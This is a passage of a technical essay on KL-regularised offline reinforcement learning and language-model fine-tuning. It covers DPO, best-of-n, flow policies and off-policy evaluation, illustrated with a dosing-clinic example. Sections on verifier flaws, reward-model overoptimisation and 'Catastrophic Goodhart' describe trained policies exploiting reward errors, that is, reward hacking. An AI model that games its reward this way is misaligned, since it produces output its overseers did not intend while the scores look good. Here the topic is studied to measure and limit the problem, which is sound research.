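They suggest that errors in the estimate did more harm than the correction did good. In the clinic, such errors would arise because nine times out of ten, a sample of ten of the doctors' treatments would contain no D. At β = 0.5, the estimated Z from those samples would average about 15.5 instead of 45.2. The results come from policies that kept gathering data, so they are only indirect evidence about learning from a fixed log, but they do suggest that leaving out Z is a reasonable choice.

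### Gradient ascent and the opposite projection

The learner can instead minimise KL(π_θ‖π*). This has a direct justification, since β times this divergence is exactly how far the network's penalised score falls below the soft value. Minimising it is therefore the same as maximising the original objective,

E_πθ[Q(s,a)] − β · KL(π_θ‖π_ref)

over the policies that the network can represent. Weighted regression solves a different problem whenever the network can't match the Gibbs policy.

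The two groups of doctors from earlier, who gave doses around 20 mg and 80 mg, show how different the answers can be. If the higher doses have an estimated value 0.85 points above the lower ones, the Gibbs policy at β = 1 gives 70 per cent of patients a dose around 80 mg and the rest a dose around 20 mg. If the network can output only one bell curve, weighted regression centres it on 62 mg with a standard deviation of 28 mg. More than a third of patients would then get between 35 and 65 mg, which the doctors almost never gave.

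The opposite projection centres the curve on 80 mg with a standard deviation of 5 mg and leaves out the lower group. Its penalised score is 0.36 below the best possible, while the score for the curve from weighted regression is about 5.7 below. Weighted regression minimises KL(π*‖π_θ), which penalises the network for missing doses that the target uses. The opposite projection minimises KL(π_θ‖π*), which penalises it for choosing doses that the target rarely uses.

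To carry out this projection, the learner draws an action from the network, works out which small change to the action would raise the objective, and adjusts the network to shift its output that way. This requires values of Q for actions that nobody took, which exposes the learner to extrapolation error. It also requires a model of the behaviour policy that gives the probability of any proposed action, as Nair and colleagues note, and they found such models hard to keep accurate as new data arrived. With a fixed log, the learner only has to fit the model once, but the model can still put too much probability between the two groups.

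Many methods avoid the second requirement by replacing the KL penalty with an imitation loss. *Policy-regularized Offline Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists three common choices: the squared distance from logged actions, the training loss of a variational autoencoder, and that of a diffusion model. The version that Park and colleagues study, DDPG+BC, maximises the average over the log of

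Q(s, μ(s)) + α · log π_θ(a|s)

where μ(s) is the average action of the network's policy, a is the logged action and α sets the strength of imitation.

Averaging log π_θ over logged actions gives −KL(π_ref‖π_θ) plus a constant. DDPG+BC therefore uses the reversed penalty, which at β = 1 would give D to 64 per cent of the clinic's patients instead of 13 per cent. It doesn't solve the problem of the two groups either, because the imitation term pulls a single bell curve towards 50 mg, the average logged dose. The two penalties are equal only in special cases, such as when the policy and the logged behaviour are bell curves of the same width.

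Even then, gradient ascent and weighted regression can disagree, because a log is finite. Suppose 1,000 logged doses follow a bell curve centred on 50 mg with a standard deviation of 5 mg, and estimated value rises by 0.2 per mg. At β = 0.25, the Gibbs policy is centred on 70 mg. Gradient ascent can reach that dose. Weighted regression centres its policy on a weighted average of the logged doses, so the centre can't exceed the highest one, typically about 66 mg. Whether 70 mg is an improvement depends on whether the value estimate still holds beyond the data.

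### Choosing among sampled actions

A learner can also leave the imitation model as it is and apply Q only when a decision is due. The procedure has three steps:

1. Draw N candidate actions from the imitation model.
2. Compute Q for each candidate.
3. Choose one candidate at random with probability proportional to exp(Q/β), or simply take the one with the highest Q.

Neither version requires computing Z. Choosing at random with exponential weights approaches the Gibbs policy as N grows, because actions that are common under the reference policy appear more often among the candidates and the weights supply the exponential factor. Taking the best candidate, which language-model developers call best-of-n sampling, approaches the greedy policy instead. The table applies both versions to the clinic.

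| Candidates | D's share, random choice at β = 0.5 | D's share, best candidate | True value, best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1.24 |
| 10 | 9% | 10% | 1.68 |
| 100 | 46% | 63% | 1.05 |
| 1,000 | 64% | 100% | 0.50 |

With ten candidates, both versions mostly avoid D because it is usually not among them. More generally, the policy can choose an action from a group only if at least one of the N candidates belongs to it, so no group can become more than N times as likely as under the imitation model, however wrong Q is. A quantiliser provides the same kind of cap.

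A small N also limits the harm from a slightly faulty imitation model. The smoothed model described earlier gave an untried treatment, E, a probability of 1 in 1,005, and the Gibbs policy raised it to 84 per cent because E had an extrapolated value of 10. With ten candidates, E's share can't exceed 1 per cent. Raising N brings the policy closer to the Gibbs formula but removes this protection.

Critic-regularised regression adds a step of this kind after training. Wang, Novikov and colleagues draw candidates from the trained policy, not the imitation model, and resample them with weights proportional to exp(Q/β), which they found generally improved performance. However, the trained policy already contains one factor of exp(Q/β). Resampling adds a second, which halves the effective temperature when there are many candidates. At the clinic, a policy trained at β = 1 would give D to 66 per cent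 of patients after resampling, compared with 13 per cent before. Anyone who chose β = 1 as a safety limit would have to allow for this.

Sampling candidates takes extra computation at every decision. It also requires a good imitation model, because most samples from a single bell curve fitted to the two groups of doses would be doses that nobody gave.

### Diffusion and flow models

Diffusion and flow models can represent several separate groups of actions. A *diffusion model* learns to remove noise that was added to actions. To generate an action, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise in many small steps. According to Nahim and colleagues, diffusion policies often need 5 to 100 network evaluations per action, which can be too slow for a robot.

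A *flow model* learns a velocity at each point and follows it from noise to an action, usually in fewer steps. To train one, the learner draws a noise sample x₀, a logged action a and a time t between 0 and 1, and computes the point

x_t = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·a

It then trains the network by squared error to predict the velocity a − x₀ at that point. The paths between many pairs of noise and action pass through the same point, so the best prediction is their average velocity. Following these averages from t = 0 to t = 1 turns noise into actions with the same distribution as the logged actions.

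Either kind of model imitates the log unless Q changes its output. Nahim and colleagues call the Gibbs policy an idealised target for such methods, because it assumes access to the true Q.

*Energy-weighted flow matching* multiplies each record's squared error by exp(Q(s,a)/β), so the best prediction at each point is a weighted average of the velocities. Training on actions from the Gibbs policy would give the same average, because weighting logged actions by exp(Q/β) and renormalising turns the reference policy into the Gibbs policy. The method is therefore exact given unlimited data, a flexible enough network and exact integration of the velocities. It is weighted regression with a more flexible kind of policy. It handles both groups of doses correctly, but at β = 0.5 the clinic's log still has an effective sample size of only 23.

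The learner can also keep the imitation model and steer it while it removes noise. Let p_t(x) be the distribution of logged actions after noise has been added, and p*_t(x) the corresponding distribution for actions from the Gibbs policy. Then

p*_t(x) = p_t(x) · E[exp(Q(s,a)/β) | x] / Z(s)

where the expectation is over the clean actions that could have produced the noisy action x. A diffusion model uses the gradient of log p_t to decide how to remove noise. Taking the gradient of the logarithm of this equation removes Z, which doesn't depend on x, and leaves one correction to add:

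gradient of log E[exp(Q(s,a)/β) | x]

The correction averages the exponentials and then takes the logarithm. Using the expected Q of the clean action instead can rank noisy actions wrongly. Suppose one noisy action is equally likely to have come from an action worth 0 or an action worth 4, while another could only have come from an action worth 2.2. The second has the higher expected Q, 2.2 against 2. At β = 1, the correct quantity is 3.3 for the first and 2.2 for the second. The first ranks higher because later steps can still move towards the action worth 4.

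*Contrastive energy prediction* trains a separate network to estimate the required logarithm. The learner samples several actions from the imitation model, gives each a weight of exp(Q/β), and then adds noise to it. The network receives only the noisy versions and predicts each one's share of the total weight. With unlimited data and a perfect network, its output differs from the logarithm only by a constant, which does not affect the gradient. This method is therefore also exact in principle, unlike guidance by expected Q.

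Even an exact method reproduces the effects of any errors in Q, so an approximate method may do better or worse by accident.

Nahim and colleagues' survey also covers newer methods, including some from 2025 that combine a pre-trained flow model with policy improvement by Q-learning. Others generate an action in a single step or restrict the policy to the support of the data. Training a flow model to increase Q generally does not produce the Gibbs policy unless the penalty is KL(π‖π_ref), so faster methods can be less exact.

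According to the survey, an action's probability is also much harder to compute under a flow policy than under a bell curve. A cautious clinic would therefore have difficulty monitoring how many nats its policy had moved from the doctors'.

### How the routes compare

In a large experiment, Park and colleagues compared three of the routes, which were weighted regression, DDPG+BC and best-candidate selection. They paired these with three ways of learning values, namely SARSA, implicit Q-learning and *contrastive reinforcement learning*, which estimates how likely an action is to lead to a given goal. They used two value learners in each of eight simulated environments, for a total of 16 settings.

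In every setting, they separately varied the amount of data used to learn the values and the policy. The values did not depend on the policy, so the three routes could start from the same Q. They did 15,488 training runs in total, eight for each combination. DDPG+BC matched or beat weighted regression in 15 of the 16 settings. The scores below are averages over all the data sizes.

| Environment and value method | Weighted regression | DDPG+BC | Best candidate |
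|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, implicit Q-learning | 99 | 191 | 140 |
| Cheetah, SARSA | 78 | 131 | 89 |
| Large maze with varying goals, contrastive | 37 | 58 | 51 |
| Large maze, implicit Q-learning | 12 | 17 | 24 |
| Kitchen, implicit Q-learning | 80 | 86 | 75 |
| Robot arm controlled from images, implicit Q-learning | 23 | 20 | 14 |

Park and colleagues offer three explanations. First, weighted regression can choose only averages of logged actions, while DDPG+BC can move some way beyond them towards actions with higher Q. Second, weighting leaves few effective samples, and on a small maze dataset weighted regression overfitted badly when the weights were strong. Third, the weights are always positive, so training raises the probability of every logged action, however bad. If the states never repeat, a flexible network could memorise the log, which would undo the weighting.

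The largest gaps, on the walker and cheetah, fit the first explanation. The data for both came from exploratory policies that performed poorly, so averages of logged actions leave much room for improvement. Weighted regression also benefited mainly from more policy data, whereas DDPG+BC with weaker imitation benefited from better values too.

Park and colleagues conclude that practitioners should always prefer the gradient method. That advice is sound for someone who wants the highest return and has good value estimates, but it is too strong for a cautious user. The experiment measured return in simulators, not distance from the log, and their first explanation for the result is that DDPG+BC chooses actions outside the logged range. A clinic whose outcome scores omit some side effects might reasonably accept a lower estimated return to stay within doses that doctors have used.

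They also tuned the strength of imitation, or the number of candidates, separately for every setting and data size, which a clinic with only logged data could not do. The comparison therefore shows what each method can achieve when it is well tuned.

Another part of the study examined where policies go wrong. Park and colleagues let trained policies gather more data and measured how far their actions were from an expert's. In many tasks, accuracy improved only in the states that the policies themselves visited, while accuracy on logged states stayed flat. They conclude that unfamiliar states are often the main obstacle. One of their remedies moves each action a small step uphill on Q just before the policy takes it:

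a ← a + step size × (gradient of Q with respect to a)

This raised returns on many tasks. But it adds no penalty for departing from the logged data, and it relies on Q in the states with the least data. A clinic that first limited its policy's divergence and then added this step would no longer know whether the limit held.

Springenberg, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2024) applied weighted regression to much larger networks in *Offline Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning Scales to Large Models*. Their method samples ten actions from a slightly older copy of the policy and weights them by exp(Q/β), with an estimated normaliser. This removes the restriction to logged actions but makes the reference policy change during training. They therefore add a separate imitation loss, which they describe as necessary to stop the policy from settling on overrated actions far from the data. A single setting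 adjusts the method between pure imitation and pure improvement.

The method outperformed strong imitation baselines on 132 control tasks. Springenberg and colleagues also report that it recovered expert performance on a real-robot benchmark from data of mixed quality, and that a model with a billion parameters can choose actions 20 times a second. These results make weighted regression a serious option for large models. The main comparison was with imitation, not gradient ascent, so the results don't contradict Park and colleagues.

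Nair and colleagues had already used AWAC on three physical robots, which turned a valve, opened a drawer and repositioned an object. Training on earlier data produced reasonable policies, and practice on the robots then steadily improved them. Only the first stage is comparable to learning from a fixed log, because during practice the robots could try actions whose value had been overestimated, and the failures would appear in the new data.

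## Training language models from stored responses

For a language model, the prompt is the state and the whole response is the action. The reference policy is the starting model, as it was before this round of training. The value comes from a *reward model*, a network trained to predict which responses people prefer, or from a *verifier*, a program that checks something definite such as the answer to a maths problem. No further decision follows a complete response, so Q is simply the reward r(x,y) for response y to prompt x, and the best penalised policy is

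π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Unlike the clinic, a developer doesn't have to estimate the reference policy, because a language model gives the exact probability of any response. But Z(x) is a sum over every possible text, which no one can compute.

If a verifier gives a reward of 1 for a correct response and 0 otherwise, the formula multiplies the odds of a correct response by exp(1/β). At β = 0.1 this factor is about 22,000, so a model that solves a problem 1 per cent of the time would solve it 99.6 per cent of the time after training. Every accepted response gains by the same factor, including incorrect ones that the verifier accepts. If another 0.5 per cent of the original model's responses exploit a flaw in the verifier, such responses would make up a third of the trained model's output.

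### From whole responses to tokens

A model writes a response one token at a time, so the target for whole responses has to become a target for each token. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *GIST*, define Z(s) for any unfinished text s as the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's ways of completing it. The probability of the next token a is then

π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) · Z(s,a) / Z(s)

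where Z(s,a) is the same average after adding the token. Multiplying these probabilities along a response cancels every intermediate Z and leaves exp(r/β)/Z(x), so the token policies reproduce the target for whole responses exactly. β·log Z(s) is the soft value of the unfinished text.

Suppose the reference model solves a problem 20 per cent of the time overall, but 80 per cent of the time when it opens with a certain token, which it chooses 10 per cent of the time. At β = 0.1 the ratio of the two averages is almost exactly 4, so the target raises that token's probability from 10 to 40 per cent. The ratio can never exceed 1 divided by the token's reference probability, so a token that the reference already chooses 90 per cent of the time can become at most 11 per cent more likely.

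### Learning from preferences without a reward model

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts from the same formula but solves it for the reward:

r(x,y) = β·log[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β·log Z(x)

Any policy is therefore the optimal penalised policy for some reward, and training the policy can replace training a reward model. The data are pairs of responses to one prompt, with a record of which one a person preferred. The usual model of such choices, the Bradley–Terry model, makes the probability of preferring y₁ to y₂ equal to σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). Both rewards contain β·log Z(x), because both responses answer the same prompt, so the term cancels when we subtract. The learner minimises the average over the log of

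−log σ( β·log[π(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)] − β·log[π(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)] )

where y₁ is the preferred response.

We can check the algebra on the clinic example by taking its four treatments as the only possible responses to a prompt. At β = 1, the Gibbs policy's log-ratio is 2.568 for D and −0.432 for A. The difference is 3.0, which matches the difference between their estimates. Someone whose preferences followed those estimates would choose D over A 95 per cent of the time.

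The cancellation also removes some of the protection against moving far from the reference. If the policy halves the probabilities of both A and D and moves the freed probability to a response that no one has compared, the loss for that pair does not change. The exact optimum for the true reward stays close to the reference, but the loss does not keep the policy close on responses outside the log. Small samples can also drive a logged response's probability towards zero. If nine of ten people prefer D to A, the fitted reward gap is log 9, or about 2.2. If all ten do, the fitted gap is infinite, and the loss keeps falling as A's probability approaches zero, whatever the value of β.

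### Best-of-n as a Gibbs policy

Best-of-n sampling needs no training. It draws n responses from the reference model and returns the one with the highest score. Let u be the fraction of the reference model's responses that score below a given response. If no two responses tie, best-of-n multiplies that response's probability by n·u^(n−1), which equals n·exp((n−1)·log u). Best-of-n is therefore exactly a Gibbs policy with reward log u and temperature 1/(n−1).

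Averaging the logarithm of that factor over the selected responses gives the divergence from the reference:

KL = log n − (n−1)/n

When responses can tie, this formula gives an upper bound on the KL divergence from the reference policy. The divergence is at most 1.40 nats for best-of-10 and 3.62 nats for best-of-100. At the clinic, where ties are common, it is 1.25 nats for best-of-10.

A Gibbs policy with the same divergence as best-of-n does slightly better on the original reward. If rewards under the reference are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, best-of-10 raises the average by 1.54σ and the Gibbs policy raises it by 1.67σ. But best-of-n depends only on the ranking, so raising D's estimate from 4 to 40 would not change its choices. With β fixed, the same change would lead the Gibbs policy to give D to almost everyone.

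### Using responses that another model wrote

Policy-gradient training usually samples responses from the current model, then makes those with above-average rewards more likely and the rest less likely. Stored responses came from an older or different model, so the standard correction weights each one by the ratio of its probability under the current model to its probability under the model that generated it. That ratio is a product over tokens, so small differences compound. If the log-ratio at each of 1,000 tokens varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.05, the effective sample size is only about 8 per cent of the number of responses.

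In *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026) examine which updates leave the optimal policy unchanged once the learner reaches it. They consider updates that subtract a baseline for the prompt from each response's reward and optionally multiply the result by a weight. They prove that only two such designs can leave the optimal policy unchanged. One uses the full product of token ratios, and the other combines a KL penalty with a baseline equal to the prompt's soft value.

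Suppose the clinic trains a policy without either. The policy has one adjustable score per treatment, and each update uses the logged records unweighted, with the average estimate of 1.27 as the baseline. Each score then rises in proportion to the treatment's logged probability times its advantage, which is 0.069 for B, 0.066 for C and 0.027 for D. The policy ends up giving everyone B, although C and D have higher estimates, because the doctors used B more often.

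The KL penalty fixes this by replacing the reward with an adjusted reward:

R(x,y) = r(x,y) − β·log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]

At the Gibbs policy, the adjusted reward R equals the soft value for every response the reference allows. Subtracting the soft value from R therefore makes every term in the update zero, regardless of where the responses came from. The learner can't compute the soft value directly, so it subtracts the average of R over the stored responses to the prompt, which equals the soft value at the Gibbs policy. This argument fails when a tool returns random results, because R then varies even at the Gibbs policy and the update generally moves the policy away from it.

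Cao and colleagues also show that lowering the baseline by a constant δ below its correct value is equivalent to adding imitation of the log with weight δ, and that this is a form of pessimism. Without the shift, their guarantee requires the log to cover every policy the learner might choose, but with it, the learned policy performs nearly as well as any policy that the log covers well. The shift in their theorem is small, about 0.004 for 10,000 prompts with eight responses each. The improved guarantee also requires the set of available policies to contain certain blends of any two of its members, a condition that a particular neural network may not satisfy.

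### Making the adjusted rewards equal

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards*, turn the equality of adjusted rewards into a loss. For m stored responses to one prompt, their method (GGPO) minimises

β·log[(1/m)·Σ_i exp(R_i/β)] − (1/m)·Σ_i R_i

This loss is zero when all the adjusted rewards are equal and positive otherwise. If a group contains one record of each of the clinic's treatments, the policy still matches the doctors' and β = 1, the loss is 0.73. If the policy again keeps one adjustable score per treatment, a training step raises D's score and lowers the other three. If the responses came from the learner, the average loss over very large groups would exactly equal the learner's shortfall from the best penalised score. For the doctors' policy, that shortfall is 0.162. With another model's responses, the shortfall is at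 most the average loss over very large groups multiplied by the largest ratio between the two models' probabilities. The update never computes this ratio, but the bound can be very weak for long responses.

In the main experiments, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, was trained on maths problems for 8,000 updates, with settings that included β = 0.01 and eight responses per prompt. The baselines were GRPO, which compares each reward with the average for its prompt, and AGRO, which minimises the variance of the adjusted rewards. The table gives average accuracy on five maths benchmarks.

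| Method | Reference updated every 160 steps | Fixed reference | New responses only every 128 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 42.4% | 42.6% | 39.0% |
| AGRO | 45.1% | 41.5% | about 40.9% |
| GGPO | 46.6% | 33.0% | 46.4% |

In the last column, GRPO kept a fixed reference and the other methods updated theirs. GGPO worked best with old responses. Truncated importance weights raised GRPO's score in the last column to only 40.7 per cent. A single response from the trained model was correct more often than the best of four from the starting model (46.6 against 38.6 per cent) and almost as often as the best of eight.

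But GGPO did worst when the reference stayed fixed. If every round reached its target exactly, updating the reference 50 times would be equivalent to dividing β by 50. A smaller β can't explain the gain by itself, because at β = 0.01 the original target already multiplies the odds of a correct response by e¹⁰⁰. The benefit presumably comes from how training approaches the target. The successful version did not stay tied to the starting model, which matters to a cautious developer.

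A separate test used one fixed pool of responses for 400 updates. GGPO raised accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, from about 33 per cent to 59.8 per cent after 240 updates, but accuracy then fell. AGRO and GRPO with truncated weights also peaked at 240 updates. By 160 updates, importance weights for GGPO would have had an effective sample size below a thousandth of the number of responses. The researchers saw the decline because they kept testing the model on problems with known answers, and a developer without such problems would have had no clear signal to stop.

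### Choosing which stored responses and tokens to use

*GIST* chooses what to train on before training begins. Its analysis starts from how the Gibbs target differs from the reference policy. The target gives correct responses more probability than the reference does, and the increase can be large only at tokens that are unlikely under the reference. Incorrect responses get less probability under the target, and the ones that matter most are those the reference generates often.

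For each prompt, the method draws 16 responses at the model's normal randomness and 16 at much lower randomness, which mostly produces the model's most likely text. It keeps four correct responses from the first batch and four incorrect ones from the second. It trains only on tokens with below-average probability in the correct responses and tokens with above-average probability in the incorrect ones.

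Huang and colleagues tested this with weighted regression at β = 0.1. Qwen3-0.6B scored 45.8 per cent on the GSM8K school maths problems, compared with 43.8 per cent when it trained on all 32 responses to the same prompts. It also trained on two thirds fewer tokens. Replacing the unlikely tokens with the most likely ones lowered the score to 44.1 per cent, and choosing the same number of tokens at random gave 44.8 per cent.

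These comparisons support the rule for correct responses but hardly test the rule for incorrect ones. At β = 0.1, an incorrect response has about 1/22,000 of the weight of a correct one, so it barely affects training. Selection also improved every result under ordinary fine-tuning, which imitates all selected responses equally, including the incorrect ones, so the improvement is not evidence that the model learned to avoid the selected errors. The gain on GSM8K is about 26 of 1,319 questions. Because the method selects tokens, training only approximates the Gibbs target. The method also discards the hardest prompts because they have too few correct responses.

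Some logs contain only good demonstrations. For these, *GIFT* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula at each token, with a reward of 1 for the demonstrated token and 0 for every other token. If the starting model gives the demonstrated token a probability of 0.1, the target at β = 0.5 is 0.45. As β falls to zero, the target approaches 1 and the method becomes ordinary fine-tuning. Qwen2.5-7B trained with GIFT and then with reinforcement learning averaged 59.6 per cent on six reasoning benchmarks, 4.5 points more than when ordinary fine-tuning came first. This supports keeping some of the starting model's variety before further training, but it does not test whether the method protects against a wrong reward.

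### When a learned reward is wrong

Verifiers for maths are usually reliable, but learned reward models are less so. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied their errors in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). A large "gold" reward model stood in for human judges and labelled the data for smaller proxy models. The researchers then optimised policies against the proxies and measured the gold score. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gain in gold score roughly followed

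d·(a − b·d) for best-of-n, and d·(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning

where a and b depend on the proxy. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and vanishes at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence. Larger proxies and more data delayed the fall.

Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning did not measurably improve the gold score at a given divergence. The penalty acted like stopping training early, although they warned that this might depend on their settings. Similarly, the true value at the clinic rose and then fell as β decreased.

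Some kinds of error do not make true value fall. Suppose the true value and the error are independent under the reference policy, and both follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation. A Gibbs policy for their sum then raises both equally, so half of the apparent improvement is real, and true value keeps rising as β approaches zero. The fall that Gao and colleagues measured must therefore come from errors that are not independent of true value or not normally distributed.

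In *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso identify one such case, in which errors in the reward are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential. Suppose one response in t³ has an error above t, so that an error above a million occurs once in 10¹⁸ responses. A policy that writes such responses one time in 1,000 gains about 1,000 points of reward, yet its divergence from the reference is only 0.034 nats. The other 999 responses are no better than before. With a larger t, a policy can gain more reward for less divergence, so Z is infinite at every β and the penalised objective has no best policy.

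With lighter tails, the same shift requires a much larger KL divergence. If one response in e^t has an error above t, shifting the policy as before towards errors above a million requires about 1,000 nats, or roughly one nat per point gained. Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, weakening the penalty can raise true value without limit. They measured the tails of existing reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed errors.

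That finding is reassuring about only one kind of failure. A verifier's score of 0 or 1 has no tail, but training can still amplify a flaw in the verifier. D's error at the clinic is also bounded, but it does harm because it is large for a bad treatment and so is not independent of the true value. Even a small total divergence can hide an important change in behaviour, as the Mixtral teacher's silence showed.

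### Penalties that grow faster than KL

The KL penalty is vulnerable to rare errors because it grows only with the logarithm of the probability ratio. The *chi-squared divergence* grows with the ratio itself:

χ²(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · [π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) − 1]²

In the heavy-tailed example, the χ² divergence is about 10¹², compared with 0.034 for the KL divergence. If a reward model's errors have standard deviation σ under the reference policy, moving to a new policy can raise the average error by at most σ·√χ². A developer can estimate σ from logged responses that the reference policy generated. There is no comparable bound that uses only σ and the KL divergence.

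The chi-squared penalty also helps in the clinic example. When the penalty is weak enough for the best policy to reach an estimated value of 1.63, that policy gives D to 6.5 per cent of patients and has a true value of 1.41. A Gibbs policy with the same estimated value gives D to 10.6 per cent of patients and has a true value of 1.26.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues applied this penalty to preference learning in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024). Their method, χPO, adds a chi-squared term to the KL penalty. If z is the ratio π/π_ref, solving for the reward gives β·(z + log z) plus a constant for the prompt, which cancels between two responses as before. The only change to the DPO loss is therefore to replace log z with z + log z. A ratio of 1,000 adds 6.9β to the implied reward in DPO but 1,007β in χPO, so ordinary reward gaps can no longer lead to such ratios. Huang, Zhan and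 colleagues prove that χPO needs the logged data to cover only the policy it is compared with, and that KL regularisation alone is too weak to prevent overoptimisation in general.

The practical evidence for χPO is less clear. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* compares its own implementation of χPO with DPO. On summarising forum posts, χPO's summaries beat human ones 39.2 per cent of the time and DPO's 38.8 per cent. On writing positive film reviews, χPO scored 92.8 and DPO 95.0. The models were small, and the tasks may not have produced the extreme ratios that χPO guards against.

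### Correcting the reward or limiting the policy

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* mainly proposes correcting the reward instead of strengthening the penalty. After ordinary training, the reward model is trained in a second stage against best-of-64 sampling. It learns to score the selected responses low relative to the reference policy's responses, while still predicting the recorded preferences. The table shows the results on summaries, as judged by a larger language model.

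| Reward model | KL penalty | Wins against human summaries | KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

With the pessimistic reward, a policy 114 nats from the reference did as well as any other, so distance alone did not make a policy bad. But the best result was only 0.6 points above the ordinary reward with a penalty, so this experiment doesn't show that pessimism produces better summaries. The paper's guarantee also covers only best-of-n policies. Best-of-64 is at most 3.2 nats from the reference, so the policy at 114 nats was much further away than those the reward model had trained against.

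Some rewards are hard to correct in this way. *GUI-Libra* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains agents to operate websites and phone apps from stored demonstrations. At each step the reward is 1 if the agent matches the demonstrated action and 0 otherwise, so a reward of 1 is reliable, but a reward of 0 can also go to an action that would have worked equally well. Many recent methods for verifiable rewards drop the KL penalty, but Yang and colleagues found it important here because it made scores on stored steps better predictors of success on real tasks.

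They explain this with a lower bound on the chance of completing a task of H steps:

success ≥ 1 − H·C·(1 − M − η)

M is the average probability of the demonstrated action on stored screens, and η is the average probability of other valid actions. C is the largest ratio between how often the agent visits a screen and how often that screen appears in the data. The bound assumes that every failure involves at least one invalid action and that the agent never reaches a screen missing from the data. For ten steps with M = 0.9 and C = 1, it guarantees 80 per cent success if η is 0.08, but only 20 per cent if η is 0.02. The score on the stored steps is 0.9 in both cases. A KL limit helps by restricting how much C and η can change.

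The bound gives a reason for the effect but is too loose to provide a usable number. In a ten-step task where the rarest stored screen has a frequency of 1 in 1,000, a limit of 0.01 nats per decision still allows C to rise by about 1,400, so the guarantee is vacuous. The finding also concerns how well a score predicts success, not success itself.

This is compatible with the result for summaries, where the second training stage had already lowered the rewards that a distant policy could exploit, so the penalty mostly prevented useful changes. The interface agents' reward remained flawed throughout training, and staying near the demonstrations kept the agents on screens where matching the recorded action was still informative. In the maths experiments, the rewards were mostly accurate and moving the reference helped. How close a language model should stay to its starting point therefore depends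 on how reliable its reward is for responses unlike the stored ones. Neither β nor the KL divergence measures that reliability.

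## Checking a policy before it is deployed

Before a clinic deploys a new policy, it has outcomes only from the old one. *Off-policy evaluation* uses those outcomes to estimate how the new policy would perform. It can show that D's estimate is inflated if the clinic has kept some records out of training, but it quickly becomes less precise as the new policy differs more from the old one.

### Reweighting the old policy's outcomes

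The standard method, *importance weighting*, multiplies each logged reward by a ratio of probabilities and takes the average:

estimated value = (1/n) · Σ_i w_i·r_i, with w_i = π(a_i|s_i)/π_b(a_i|s_i)

Here n is the number of records and π_b is the behaviour policy. If the new policy takes an action twice as often as the doctors did, each record of that action counts twice. The estimate is right on average if the records were not used to choose the policy and π_b gives positive probability to every action the new policy takes. For a Gibbs policy whose reference is the behaviour policy, the weight is exp(Q(s,a)/β)/Z(s).

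At β = 1, each record of A has a weight of 0.65 and each record of D a weight of 13. The effective sample size measures how much information this unevenness costs:

effective sample size = (Σ_i w_i)² / Σ_i w_i²

| β | Weight of each D record | Effective sample size of 1,000 records | Standard error of the estimated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.8 | 902 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 13.0 | 388 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 66.0 | 23 | 1.05 |

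The standard errors in the last column are roughly 5 divided by the square root of the effective sample size, assuming that individual rewards have a standard deviation of 5. At β = 0.5, the standard error is larger than the difference between the new policy's true value, 0.85, and the doctors' 1.235, so a test on a fresh log of 1,000 patients could easily fail to show that the policy is harmful.

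The effective sample size can also be misleadingly high because the log is missing the records that would have the largest weights. If a log of 100 patients contained no D, its effective sample size for the β = 1 policy would be about 87, although the true probabilities imply 39. The problem would be detectable from the average weight, which would be only 0.88 when it should be close to one.

### KL divergence as a control on variance

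In a large log, n divided by the effective sample size equals the average weight over actions drawn from the new policy. The logarithm of that average is at least the average log-weight, which is the KL divergence, so the effective sample size is at most n·exp(−KL). At β = 1 this bound is 757, well above the actual effective sample size of 388.

A large KL divergence therefore guarantees an imprecise evaluation, but an evaluation can also be imprecise when the divergence is small. For example, if a policy raises an action's probability from one in a million to one in 100, the divergence is only 0.08 nats, yet the effective sample size falls to about 1 per cent of the log.

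Aminian, Behnamnia and colleagues (2024), in *Semi-supervised Batch Learning From Logged Data*, get around this by capping the weights. They replace any behaviour probability below a threshold ν with ν itself. For a single decision with rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

true value ≥ capped estimate − 2·log(1/δ)/(3νn) − √[(√(2M)/ν + 2)·log(1/δ)/n]

where M is the smaller of KL(π‖π_b) and KL(π_b‖π). With the clinic's probabilities at β = 1, 1,000 records, ν = 0.1 and 95 per cent confidence, the total deduction is 0.17. For a policy identical to the doctors' it would be 0.10. Setting ν to 0.01, which leaves D's weight uncapped, raises the deduction for the β = 1 policy to 0.62.

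Penalising KL divergence during learning also makes the value estimate less noisy, which is a reason to use the penalty apart from distrust of Q. The penalty can be computed without outcomes, so a clinic could use records of patients whose results it never received. However, the proof of the bound relies on Bernstein's inequality, which here assumes that the policy was chosen before looking at the records. The bound therefore supports using the penalty, but it isn't guaranteed to hold for a policy learned from the same records.

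### Long episodes

The weights of the decisions in an episode multiply, just as the weights of the tokens in a stored response do. The table gives the effective sample size of 1,000 episodes, assuming that every decision in an episode is like the clinic's single decision and independent of the others.

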